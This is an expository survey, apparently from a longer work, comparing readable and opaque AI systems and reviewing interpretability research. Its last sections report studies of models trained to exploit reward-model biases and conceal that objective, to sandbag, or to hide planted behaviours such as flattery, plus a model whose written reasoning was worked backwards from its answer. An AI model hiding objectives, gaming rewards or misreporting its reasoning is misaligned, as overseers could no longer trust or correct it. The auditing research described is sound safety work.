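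The program's structure, as well as its size, makes it hard to check. A disk can hold as much text as a huge program, but a manufacturer can test the disk by sampling because each spot is nearly independent of the others. A program's states branch into one another, so the number of routes through it explodes. In a mind, beliefs also depend on other beliefs throughout the system, so an error can spread. Cherniak expects the program to be a patchwork of special-purpose procedures, with few general principles that a checker could use to cover many cases at once.

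Cherniak also argues that nobody has specified what would count as correct in a program for a mind. Perfect logic is far too slow for a mind. A computer that checked each line of a truth table in the time light takes to cross a proton could not, in the whole history of the universe, test 140 independent beliefs for consistency. People must therefore rely on shortcuts that are sometimes wrong. A tester would have to decide how often, and in which situations, a wrong answer is acceptable, and that depends on human purposes that nobody has specified. Engineers have since proved properties of programs far longer than the few hundred lines that were the limit when he wrote, but a proof still needs a statement of what the program should do, and no such statement exists for a whole mind.

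Cherniak shares the premise of Sutton's second lesson, that the contents of a mind are vast and untidy. Sutton concludes that learning should find them, while Cherniak concludes that nobody could verify the result, whoever or whatever produced it. He expected brain-inspired networks to make the problem worse. He also noticed that the genetic text available to describe the brain's wiring would fill only 10,000 to 30,000 typed pages, far less than the program for the mind that the brain supports. The same disproportion exists in trained networks, where people can read the training program but not the network it produces.

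The argument weakens Conjecture's fifth phase most. An engineer who copies human reasoning on a large scale may also copy its shortcuts and patchwork. The company could answer that it never meant to copy a whole person. It planned to leave out emotions and values where possible, and a useful program does not need two million personal memories. Without the memories, Cherniak's estimate falls from about three million elements to one million. At his rates, the program would still have a hundred million statements and a million errors.

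Cherniak limited his conclusion to programs with the tangled structure of a human mind, and he left open that some simpler design might behave as intelligently as a person. He also thought that people could manage the smaller parts of such a program wherever they could separate them cleanly from the rest. A payslip reader or a lending rule is easy to separate this way, but a program meant to do the loan officer's whole job might not be.

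## Performance comparisons: what readable systems gain and lose

A short lending rule is easy to check, but a bank that adopts one also wants to know how many good loans it will lose. Engineers can estimate this by running a readable system and an opaque one on the same cases and counting each system's mistakes. They have most often done this with tables in which each row describes a borrower, patient or defendant and each column holds one fact about that person.

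### Tables of records and the supposed trade-off

In 2016, DARPA published a chart in which accuracy fell as methods became easier to understand, with deep networks the most accurate and decision trees the easiest to understand. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objected that the chart's axes had no units and that it wasn't based on data. She called it a myth that more accurate models must be harder to understand. When the columns of a table have clear meanings, she argued, simple models often perform about as well as deep networks.

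Some of her evidence came from predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Her team gained much more by reading a simple model to find problems in the data, then fixing them. The most accurate predictors the team produced were short.

Sometimes an opaque model is more accurate than a readable one, but the advantage is worth less than it seems. Aaron Bornstein describes one case in *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* (Nautilus). A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center wanted to predict which pneumonia patients could safely go home, and neural networks were right more often than any other method. But a set of readable rules, learned from the same records, included one that sent asthma patients home. The hospital had always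 put those patients in intensive care, where they did so well that asthma appeared to lower their risk. The networks had presumably learned the same pattern, but nobody could see it in them. Their higher score measured agreement with records of patients treated under that policy, and using their predictions to send asthma patients home could have killed some of them.

In all these comparisons, the readable models are also trained. A program chooses their rules or weights from data, within a limit on complexity. The tests therefore measure how much performance a model loses when it has to be readable. They're a poor guide to the performance of rules that people devise without data, as the builders of early expert systems did.

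### Three rules against COMPAS

COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. It estimates whether a person will be arrested again, and computing it takes more than 130 factors. Rudin compared it with a list of rules that an algorithm called CORELS had learned from records in Broward County, Florida:

```
IF       age is 18-20 and sex is male           THEN predict arrest
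ELSE IF  age is 21-23 and 2-3 prior offences    THEN predict arrest
ELSE IF  more than 3 prior offences             THEN predict arrest
ELSE                                            predict no arrest
```

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS made correct predictions at similar rates, both for people who were arrested again within two years and for people who weren't.

CORELS looks for the list that minimises

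$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}$$

The constant $\lambda$ is the penalty added to the error rate for each rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a three-rule list that misclassifies 34% of cases totals 0.37, and a five-rule list that misclassifies 33% totals 0.38, so CORELS keeps the shorter list. Finding the best list is computationally hard in general, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

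A short list also reduces the chance of clerical mistakes. If staff get 1% of form entries wrong, the chance of at least one error among 130 entries is $1 - 0.99^{130}$, or about 73%. With three entries, it is about 3%.

Experts designed COMPAS by hand rather than training a network, though the case has become a standard argument against opaque AI. COMPAS is opaque because it is a trade secret, and Rudin thinks people could read it if the company published it. The comparison shows that courts could replace a secret score with a public one and lose little or no accuracy. That matters a great deal for auditability, but it is almost no evidence about deep learning.

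Julia Dressel and Hany Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS correctly predicted whether Broward County defendants would reoffend about 65% of the time, while a linear model using only age and number of prior convictions was correct about 67% of the time. Neither is very accurate, and when so much of the outcome can't be predicted from the available facts, a complicated model can improve little on a simple one.

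### Why a simple model may be among the best

Rudin's more general argument depends on this kind of unpredictability. She calls the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best the Rashomon set. If many different models fit the data about equally well, she argues, at least one of them is probably simple.

Suppose the lender has records of 1,600 borrowers, 100 for each of the 16 combinations of four yes-or-no facts. A decision table gives one answer for each combination, so there are $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ possible tables. In ten of the groups the history is clear, and 85 of the 100 borrowers turned out the same way. In the other six, borrowers split 51 to 49. The best table follows the majority everywhere and is right about

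$$10 \times 85 + 6 \times 51 = 1{,}156$$

borrowers, or 72.3%. Reversing its answer for an evenly split group costs only two more mistakes, whereas reversing it for a clear group costs 70. The bank can therefore set the six split groups however it likes, in $2^6 = 64$ ways, and never fall below 1,144 correct, or 71.5%.

Now suppose the rule "lend if debt is at most 40% of income" fits the majority in all ten clear groups and in three of the split ones. The rule is then correct for $850 + 3 \times 51 + 3 \times 49 = 1{,}150$ borrowers, or 71.9%. The bank gives up 0.4 percentage points of accuracy to replace 16 separate answers with one rule.

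The example works because the clear groups happen to follow a short rule. If all 16 groups were clear, the second-best table would be 4.4 points worse than the best, and the best one might not be simple. Rudin presents the argument as a hypothesis about what often happens. It seems most plausible for outcomes like arrests and loan defaults, where chance plays a large part, and less plausible for chess or image recognition, where the right answer is nearly certain but depends on many details at once.

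A large Rashomon set also makes a decision harder to defend. The 64 tables disagree about 600 of the 1,600 borrowers. An applicant from one of the split groups could fairly ask why the bank chose a table that refuses her over an equally good one that doesn't, and the bank can't answer by citing accuracy.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites earlier work by the statistician David Hand, who showed that simple models often reach more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a well-known collection of datasets.

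If guessing the most common outcome gives 40% errors, the best model 20%, and a simple model 22%, the simple model has 90% of the best model's predictive power in Hand's sense. Its extra errors, 2 per 100 cases, can still matter to the people they affect.

### Additive models against black boxes

The readable models that come closest to opaque ones on tables are mostly generalised additive models. Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, give the form as

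$$f(x) = g_1(x_1) + g_2(x_2) + \dots + g_k(x_k)$$

Each $g$ is a curve that a program fits to one column of the table. A loan officer can plot the curve for debt and read off how much a given rise in debt adds to the score, whatever else is true of the applicant. But a sum of separate curves can't represent an interaction between columns, such as debt being dangerous only for people without a guarantor. As *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) points out, additive models lose accuracy where such interactions dominate, though they remain competitive on small tables. One popular version, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), captures some interactions by adding terms for selected pairs of columns.

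In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin instead entered an additive model that needed no separate explanation. The model was no less accurate for this, and it won one of the prizes.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, ran a broader test, comparing seven additive models with seven common machine learning models on 20 datasets. They tuned each model carefully, for a total of 68,500 runs. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability for tabular data. Readable models could still be slightly less accurate on average, or much less accurate on some datasets.

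Doohan and colleagues instead collected published comparisons from 143 papers, covering 430 datasets. Neither additive models nor neural networks were consistently better. Networks tended to perform better on larger datasets and on those with more columns, although this advantage shrank over the years. The review depends on what the original papers reported. They often left out the size of the network, and most of the networks had a plain, older design.

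Readability also has drawbacks that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets, with no black boxes for comparison. The EBM did best overall, though for predicting numbers, a method that searches for a short formula did about as well. An algorithm that searches for the smallest good decision tree produced much smaller trees than the ordinary method, with slightly lower accuracy, but took around 100 times as long to train. Billa and colleagues call this an interpretability tax. The longer training time hardly matters for a bank that retrains its model once a quarter.

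### The standings in late 2026

The case that readable models match opaque ones on tabular data has weakened since Rudin made it, because opaque models have improved quickly. *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) presents a continually updated benchmark of 51 datasets, chosen from 1,053 because they represent real prediction tasks. It rates methods with Elo scores, as in chess, so a method with a 400-point lead over another should beat it on about 91% of datasets. The rating of a basic random forest, which averages many decision trees, is fixed at 1,000.

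In 2025, a neural network called RealMLP had an Elo rating of 1,569, the EBM had 1,292 and a linear model had 919. At those ratings, the network should have beaten the EBM on about 83% of datasets. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) lists 99 methods as of October 2026. The leader is rated 1,957 and the EBM 1,254, so the leader should beat the EBM on about 98% of datasets. Elo ratings depend on which methods are competing, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable, but the increase from 277 to 703 points is too large to ignore.

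Elo counts wins and ignores their size. Cheng and colleagues also report how far each method's error lies above that of the best method on the same dataset:

| Method | Kind | Elo | How much lower the best method's error was, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabAbax | Pretrained network | 1,676 | 11% |
| CatBoost | Hundreds of combined trees | 1,400 | 17% |
| EBM | Additive, readable | 1,254 | 21% |
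| Linear | Readable | 988 | 34% |

The last column overstates the competing models' advantage because it uses the best model for each dataset, chosen after the results were known. Even so, a lender that uses an EBM is now probably giving up a noticeable amount of accuracy compared with the newest models. It gives up much less compared with CatBoost, a type of model that has been in commercial use for years.

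The top performers are mostly tabular foundation models, which create a new difficulty for auditors. TabAbax was trained only on program-generated tables. To score a loan application, it takes the application and the bank's past records as input and makes a prediction in one pass, without further training. Its weights were therefore not learned from any real borrower's data, but any refusal may depend on every record the bank supplied. An auditor can delete records and rerun the model to see what changes, which is at least easier than retraining it.

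TabArena covers tables with 500 to 250,000 training rows for which a random split of the rows makes a fair test. It doesn't test how models perform when conditions change, as in a recession, when a lender's worst losses tend to come.

### Chess from Deep Blue to Stockfish

Chess offers a cleaner comparison, because engineers replaced a readable part of a program with a trained one and left the rest much the same. A chess program needs a search and an evaluation, which scores the positions the search reaches. People designed both parts of Deep Blue, which Sutton used as an example. Deep Blue examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them with thousands of features its designers had chosen, such as king safety. An engineer could say what any feature meant, but nobody could follow all the positions behind a single move.

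AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. A neural network scored positions and suggested moves, and a hand-written search algorithm used its output. In a 1,000-game match against Stockfish, then the leading conventional program, AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. Programmers could still read the search code, but not the chess knowledge, which was now in the network's weights.

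In 2020, Stockfish's developers added a small trained network to their own search. The blog post *Does the Bitter Lesson Have Limits?* treats the result as a defeat for scaling. The network was hundreds of times smaller than the one in Leela, an open project modelled on AlphaZero, yet the new Stockfish overtook Leela and could run on a phone. The post makes the change sound more sudden than it was, since Stockfish had already beaten Leela in a championship final that summer with its hand-written evaluation. But the network did make Stockfish stronger, and its developers said the new version would typically win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against the previous one.

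Sutton's lesson holds up better here than the blog post suggests. Learning and search are the methods he recommended, and the part that lost contained the human knowledge of chess. But Stockfish is evidence against the idea that the largest network wins, because a small network left more time for search.

Before the change, a user could ask Stockfish to break down its score into factors such as material, mobility and king safety. The developers removed the hand-written evaluation entirely in a 2024 release. The program can still show the moves it predicts for each side, and it can print a value for each piece by removing the piece and scoring the position again. These values are a post hoc explanation and leave out how the pieces work together, which is most of what a strong player would want to know.

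### Predicting what people choose

Psychologists have long written small models of how people decide. A typical one for repeated gambles keeps a running estimate $V$ of what each option pays and updates it after every reward $r$:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha (r - V)$$

If the estimate is 10, the reward is 20 and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.3, the new estimate is 13. The model has a few numbers, and each one stands for something in the theory.

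Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues compared hand-built models of this kind with a trained network in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They built the network, Centaur, by fine-tuning a language model with 70 billion weights on plain-text descriptions of 160 psychology experiments, which included more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people it had not seen in training better than the hand-built models did. Its average loss was 0.44 per choice, against 0.56 for the hand-built models, which means that it typically gave a probability of about 64% to the option the person chose, while the hand-built models gave about 57%. Centaur also did well when the team changed the story around a task or added an option.

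Critics mostly accepted the scores but disputed what they meant. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), argued that a system can predict people's choices without working as people do. They reported that Centaur could recall up to 256 digits in a memory test where people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding removed the instructions for some tasks or replaced them with misleading ones. Centaur did best with the real instructions, but on some tasks it still beat the hand-built models without them, which suggests that it partly relied on patterns in the sequence of choices. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), Sabrina Namazova and colleagues had Centaur play through whole experiments on its own, which is harder than predicting someone's next choice from all their earlier ones, and found that its behaviour drifted away from people's.

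For a psychologist, the hand-built model was itself the goal, so a seven-point gain in probability doesn't replace it. Binz and colleagues showed how to use the gain to improve a readable model. In one experiment, people chose between two products that several experts had rated. The team started with a readable strategy that a language model had proposed and looked for choices that Centaur predicted well and the strategy missed. They then revised the strategy to let people weigh the number of good ratings against the best expert's opinion. The revised version predicted about as well as Centaur. In this one small experiment, the original gap was therefore partly due to a shortcoming in the theory that a better readable model could fix.

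### Robot planning

In robotics, the readable design recently won by a wide margin on a task that suits it. *The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of getting a simulated robot arm to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack one piece at a time and never puts a larger piece on a smaller one. One was π0, a vision-language-action model, which is a trained network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. The other was a hybrid system that learned symbolic rules for stacking from 50 demonstrations, in which people had labelled the main states. A conventional planner used those rules to work out the moves, and small trained networks found the blocks and moved the arm.

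The team tested π0 in two versions, one that worked alone and one that received a correct plan step by step.

| | π0 alone | π0 with a perfect plan | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving one block | 87% | 60% | 99% |
| Three-block puzzle | 34% | 0% | 95% |
| Four-block puzzle, not in the training data | 0% | 0% | 78% |
| Energy for training | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ | 0.85 MJ |
| Energy per three-block attempt | 7.96 kJ | 6.94 kJ | 0.83 kJ |

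Training took more than a day and a half for each version of π0 and 34 minutes for the hybrid. On three blocks, the hybrid won largely because it handled blocks more reliably, as the first two rows of the table show. Three blocks need seven moves, and if each move succeeds 87% of the time, all seven succeed about 38% of the time ($0.87^7$), close to the 34% that π0 achieved. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 93%. Duggan and colleagues likewise attribute most of π0's failures to clumsy movements. Only the four-block puzzle clearly shows the value of explicit rules. There, π0 seemed to repeat the moves for three blocks, even when it had correct instructions for four.

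The energy figures exclude π0's original training, and including it would widen the gap. But that training also prepared π0 for many kinds of task, while the hybrid can only stack blocks. The comparison covers only one openly available model and one puzzle, with no physical robot. The puzzle, the Towers of Hanoi, also has precise rules, which work in a kitchen does not.

Two other hybrids have done well in more varied simulations. In *Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026), a trained model converts a scene into a list of relevant facts, and a symbolic search plans from them. The combined system completed 90% to 99.5% of tasks in two simulated household environments, far more than the same kind of model did when it handled the whole task itself. *NS-VLA* (2026) describes a robot controller that follows an explicit sequence of basic actions. After the first action, it completed 57.9% of a set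 of long tasks, compared with 25.0% and 40.9% for two kinds of conventional model.

An investigator can trace the plan in such a system because it is explicit, but cannot trace an error inside a network, such as one that made the gripper miss a block. The same limit applies to the lender's payslip reader.

### Open-ended work

Trained networks are the only systems that can do work given to them as an ordinary request. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent then scored 2.5%. Anthropic reported in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%.

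METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) puts this length at up to 27 hours for the best public models on mostly software tasks, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

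No written system competes on either measure. A programmer could write a readable program for any one of these projects, but then the programmer would be doing the work. To enter the index, a written system would have to interpret a client's brief that its programmers had never seen, and nobody has worked out how to write a program that does this. Researchers have tried making language models easier to trace, for instance by setting most of their weights to zero, but this makes the models less capable.

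Both measures also score something different from what written systems are built to do. A payroll office can't use software that gets only half its cases right, however long those cases would take a person. The agents can themselves produce readable programs, which clients can keep and inspect after the work is done.

### Where the price is known

| Task | Readable system | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
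| Predicting rearrest in one county | Three learned rules | About equal to a secret hand-made score |
| Tables of records | EBM | Small loss against older opaque models, larger against the newest |
| Scoring chess positions | Hand-written evaluation | Clear loss |
| Predicting people's choices | Hand-built psychological models | Clear loss, closed in one experiment |
| Towers of Hanoi with a robot | Hybrid with a readable plan | Large gain |
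| Freelance projects and long software tasks | None | No comparison |

Only one kind of system exists for open-ended work, so the last row can't show how much performance is lost by making a system readable. The robot result doesn't settle the question either, because the winning system still depended on trained networks for seeing and moving.

Researchers also measured errors carefully in these comparisons but judged readability by the form of the model, much as in DARPA's chart. Billa and colleagues acknowledge that no common scale exists for comparing the readability of different kinds of model. An EBM with 200 curves and dozens of paired terms counts as readable on a leaderboard, and so does a list of three rules. A loan officer could apply the three rules from memory but might not be able to predict what the EBM would do with the next applicant.

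## Experiments on understanding trained networks and simple models

An experiment could test whether a loan officer can predict what an EBM will do with the next applicant, and researchers have run several similar ones. They showed people the full workings of simple models and measured whether this helped. They have also analysed the parts of trained networks to see how much of the networks' behaviour they can explain.

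### How circuit tracing works

The nine-number loan network was small enough to solve with algebra. A language model has billions of weights, and its basic units, called neurons, are a poor starting point for analysis because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so training spreads each concept over many neurons and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

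In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic get around this by studying a second network, trained to reproduce the outputs of a language model's MLPs. MLPs are the layers that process the information at each token, and they alternate with attention layers, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The second network can have up to 30 million units, but its training penalises using many at a time. In the largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, about 235 were active on an average token. Many of these units, called features, stand for something a person can name, such as Texas or a number that ends in 6.

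Substituting the features for the MLPs gives a replacement model, a rough copy of the original. The best copy of an 18-layer research model chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were fairly hard prompts, which the original got right with less than 80% confidence. For each prompt they want to explain, the researchers therefore add the copy's errors back in as "error nodes", which nobody can interpret. They also reuse the original's attention patterns without trying to explain them. The corrected copy gives exactly the original's output on that one prompt, though it may compute it differently.

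With attention fixed, the influences on a feature simply add up. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and a connection of strength $w_{s \to t}$ to feature $t$, then the input to $t$ is

$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a feature that promotes the word "Austin" receives $2.0 \times 0.6 = 1.2$ from a Texas feature, $1.5 \times 0.4 = 0.6$ from a feature for capital cities, and 0.2 from an error node. Its total input is 2.0. The Texas feature supplies 60% of this, and the 10% from the error node is unexplained. A program draws each contribution as an arrow, and the arrows form an attribution graph.

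Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows. Another program keeps the parts that most influence the output, which typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%. Hundreds of nodes often remain, so researchers group related features by hand and label the groups.

The graph describes the substitute, so at this stage researchers have only a hypothesis. To test it, they suppress or amplify a group of features in the original network and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

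### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with Austin. It could do this by first identifying the state as Texas, or it could have memorised a similar sentence. The graph contained both a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin and a direct shortcut. When the team suppressed the Texas features in the original network and switched on California features found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered Sacramento.

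Ameisen and colleagues traced how the same model adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, and another worked out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. When they suppressed the features for the 6, the model answered 98, as though the last digits had been 9 and 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The graph captured the general structure of the computation but got some details wrong.

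One of Lindsey and colleagues' cases shows why an auditor should be careful with a model's own account of its reasoning. The model had a target answer and wrote out a calculation that arrived at it. According to the graph, the model got an intermediate number in that calculation by working backwards from the target. Anyone who read only the written steps would have thought the model used them to reach its answer.

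Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged what was satisfying themselves. They add that even the successful cases capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms, so the figure doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of the network.

Many of the failures come from taking the attention patterns as given. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to features marking the text after option B. It left out the step where the network identified 1945 as the right year, which is the step most people would want explained.

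Error nodes cause other failures. In one test, a user asked for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so the team couldn't trace the refusal to its source. The substitute probably works poorly on such text because its training data contained little like it. This weakness matters to auditors because people who want to misuse a model often write to it in unusual ways.

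The graphs are more reliable over short distances. Ameisen and colleagues removed individual features from the original network and compared the effects on other features with the influences a graph had predicted. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. But when they followed a change through many layers, the differences between the substitute network and the original built up.

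Outsiders can now repeat the procedure on models whose weights anyone can download, using a public version that Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). One common measure of success is the replacement score, the share of influence from prompt to output that passes only through features, not error nodes. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports scores of about 0.8 on two small models, GPT-2 and a Llama model with a billion weights. The best of the four designs in *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) scored 0.617. The models and prompts differ, so the lower score doesn't show that the method has got worse, but none of these scores suggests that the unexplained part will soon disappear.

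The subtitle of *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) describes many transcoder features as "neurons in disguise". If that holds widely, researchers may be able to skip part of the resource-intensive work of replacing MLPs with transcoders. Earlier, however, Ameisen and colleagues found that features did substantially better than neurons on every measure they used.

### Networks made mostly of zeros

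Researchers can train a network that is easier to explain instead of trying to explain a finished one. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues did this in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) by setting most weights to zero. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, so each neuron has only a few connections to follow.

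The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. Each task is a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, a program deletes as much of the network as it can without hurting performance, and the team calls what remains the circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, dense network with the same average loss.

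The quotation-mark circuit has nine connections. An early layer computes two signals for each token. The "quote" signal is high for any opening quotation mark, and the "type" signal is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the quote signal to find the opening mark and copies its type signal to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

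Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far and compares the average with a threshold. Suppose the signal is 1 for an open bracket and 0 for anything else, and the threshold is 0.15. In a stretch of 10 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 and a simple list with one averages 0.1, so the threshold separates them. But two open brackets among 40 tokens average only 0.05, so the circuit should misclassify a long nested list as a simple one.

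Gao and colleagues tested the complete network on long lists, and it made this mistake, as did dense networks of similar ability. An auditor would hope for this kind of result from an explanation, because the researchers predicted a fault from the network's structure and then found it in other networks whose structure they hadn't worked out.

Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Chinchilla, a dense model from 2022, had 70 billion weights. Each of the three circuits they explained in detail took a researcher about a day, and they had picked those three because they looked simple.

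In a network of fixed size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the network worse at predicting code. Making the network larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights shrank the circuits and improved its predictions. But Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse networks ever to approach the efficiency of dense ones. They suggest training a sparse network alongside a dense one, with a translation between the two. In an early test, they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse network and translated the change to the dense network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark.

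A small circuit for one task leaves open what else its weights do. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, therefore tested single weights on a wide range of text. They removed a weight, recorded where the predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when the weight matters. Then they restored the weight only where the rule applied and calculated

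$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{rule}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{removed}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

where each $L$ is the average loss. Suppose the loss is 2.000 for the intact network, 2.010 without the weight, and 2.001 with the weight restored where the rule applies. The recovery is 0.9, so the rule accounts for 90% of the damage. Restoring the weight only where the rule doesn't apply should recover very little. A weight passed if the recovery was at least 0.75 inside the rule and at most 0.25 outside it, and if the rule covered no more than half of the text.

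In Gao and colleagues' model, 15% of the nonzero weights had short descriptions that reliably passed repeated checks on fresh text. The share was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, compared with 1.5% in its dense counterpart and 0.4% in Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model. Sparse training helps, but most of the remaining weights still have no short description that passes. The test is also fairly undemanding because it covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. An auditor who knew that one of the nine loan weights matters mainly for poorer applicants still wouldn't know what debt limit those applicants face.

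### Larger networks

Many researchers expect larger networks to be harder to explain, but the few direct tests have had mixed results. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the resources needed for thorough circuit analysis rise steeply with model size, and that nobody knows whether methods developed on small models will work on the most advanced ones.

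In *Architecture, Not Scale*, Venkatesh (2026) compared six models with 160 million to 7 billion weights. He removed attention heads, the separate units of an attention layer, one at a time until a model had lost 80% of its performance on a task. For recalling simple facts, this took 93 removals in the Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights and one in a Qwen2.5 model of almost the same size. Size mattered less than model family. Venkatesh attributes the difference to an efficiency technique in Qwen2.5 that makes several heads share some of their components, but he acknowledges that the two families also differ in training.

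One decisive head also probably doesn't make a network easy to explain. Removing a head can break a behavior without showing how the network produces it. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the decisive head for facts was in the first layer, where its removal might disrupt much of the later processing. Removing a random head from a middle layer did no damage, but that doesn't rule out such a disruption.

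*What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports how faithfully substitutes like those in circuit tracing reproduced four models of different sizes. The substitute for a model with 14 billion weights was at least as faithful as those for models with 4 and 8 billion. The substitutes weren't all of the same type, so this is weak evidence about the effect of size.

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion weights from Guide Labs, a company that builds readability into training. Near its output, the model passes its results through a layer that represents more than 33,000 named concepts, along with a channel for everything the names don't cover. The score for each possible word is then an exact sum of contributions, which a reader can list.

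Madsen and colleagues trained versions of the design across a thousandfold range of computation. The concept layer made the models slightly worse, by an amount that didn't grow with scale, while measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B scored within about 10% of the average for similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

If this holds up, it contradicts the idea that making models readable requires greater sacrifices as they grow. For now, it is a company's assessment of its own model on measures the company designed. The layers before the concept layer are also an ordinary trained network, so an auditor can see that a "medical advice" concept raised a word's score, but not how those layers determined that the concept applied.

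### A planted objective

An auditor may be able to find a problem in a network without explaining the whole network. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this with a blind exercise. They trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, which are networks that score answers during training. The model first learned about these biases from invented research reports. Further training rewarded it for acting on some of them, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong, and penalised it for mentioning them. It then also acted on other biases it had only read about, such as a supposed preference for poems that end with a verse about the poem itself.

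Four teams who didn't know about the model's hidden objective searched the model for problematic behaviour and its cause, and three of them found the objective. The team that failed could only send the model messages, while the others also had its weights and training data. This suggests that more access helps auditors, but it doesn't separate the value of the weights from that of the data. An investigator can search the training documents for reports about biased reward models without understanding any of the weights.

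Lindsey and colleagues later examined the same model with circuit tracing. They found a feature for the reward-model biases that was active on all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but on only one of the same prompts without that formatting. Suppressing the bias-related features reduced the probability that the model would start one of its unrequested extra verses from about 48% to 12%. This is good evidence of a mechanism, but the researchers already knew what the model was hiding, so it doesn't show that they would have discovered it this way.

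Access also matters for detecting other kinds of deception. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues found that outside testing alone wasn't enough to identify models trained to underperform on purpose.

### Fifty-six models with secrets

Four teams and one model are a small sample, and people who already know the answer cannot repeat a blind exercise. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI investigator and the single model with 56 copies of a language model with 70 billion weights. They planted one of 14 behaviours in each copy, such as flattering users or quietly favouring Russia's interests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents describing it, and used two kinds of training to stop the model from confessing ($14 \times 2 \times 2 = 56$).

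The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what the model was hiding. A run succeeded if any guess was right. The team repeated this 16 times for each model with each set of tools.

| Tools given to the investigator | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation only | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes many openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
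| A helper model that gets the target to write the user's side of the conversation | 53.2% |
| A helper model that supplies the first words of the target's answers | 51.6% |
| Changing the target's internal activity to make it more honest | 22.3% |

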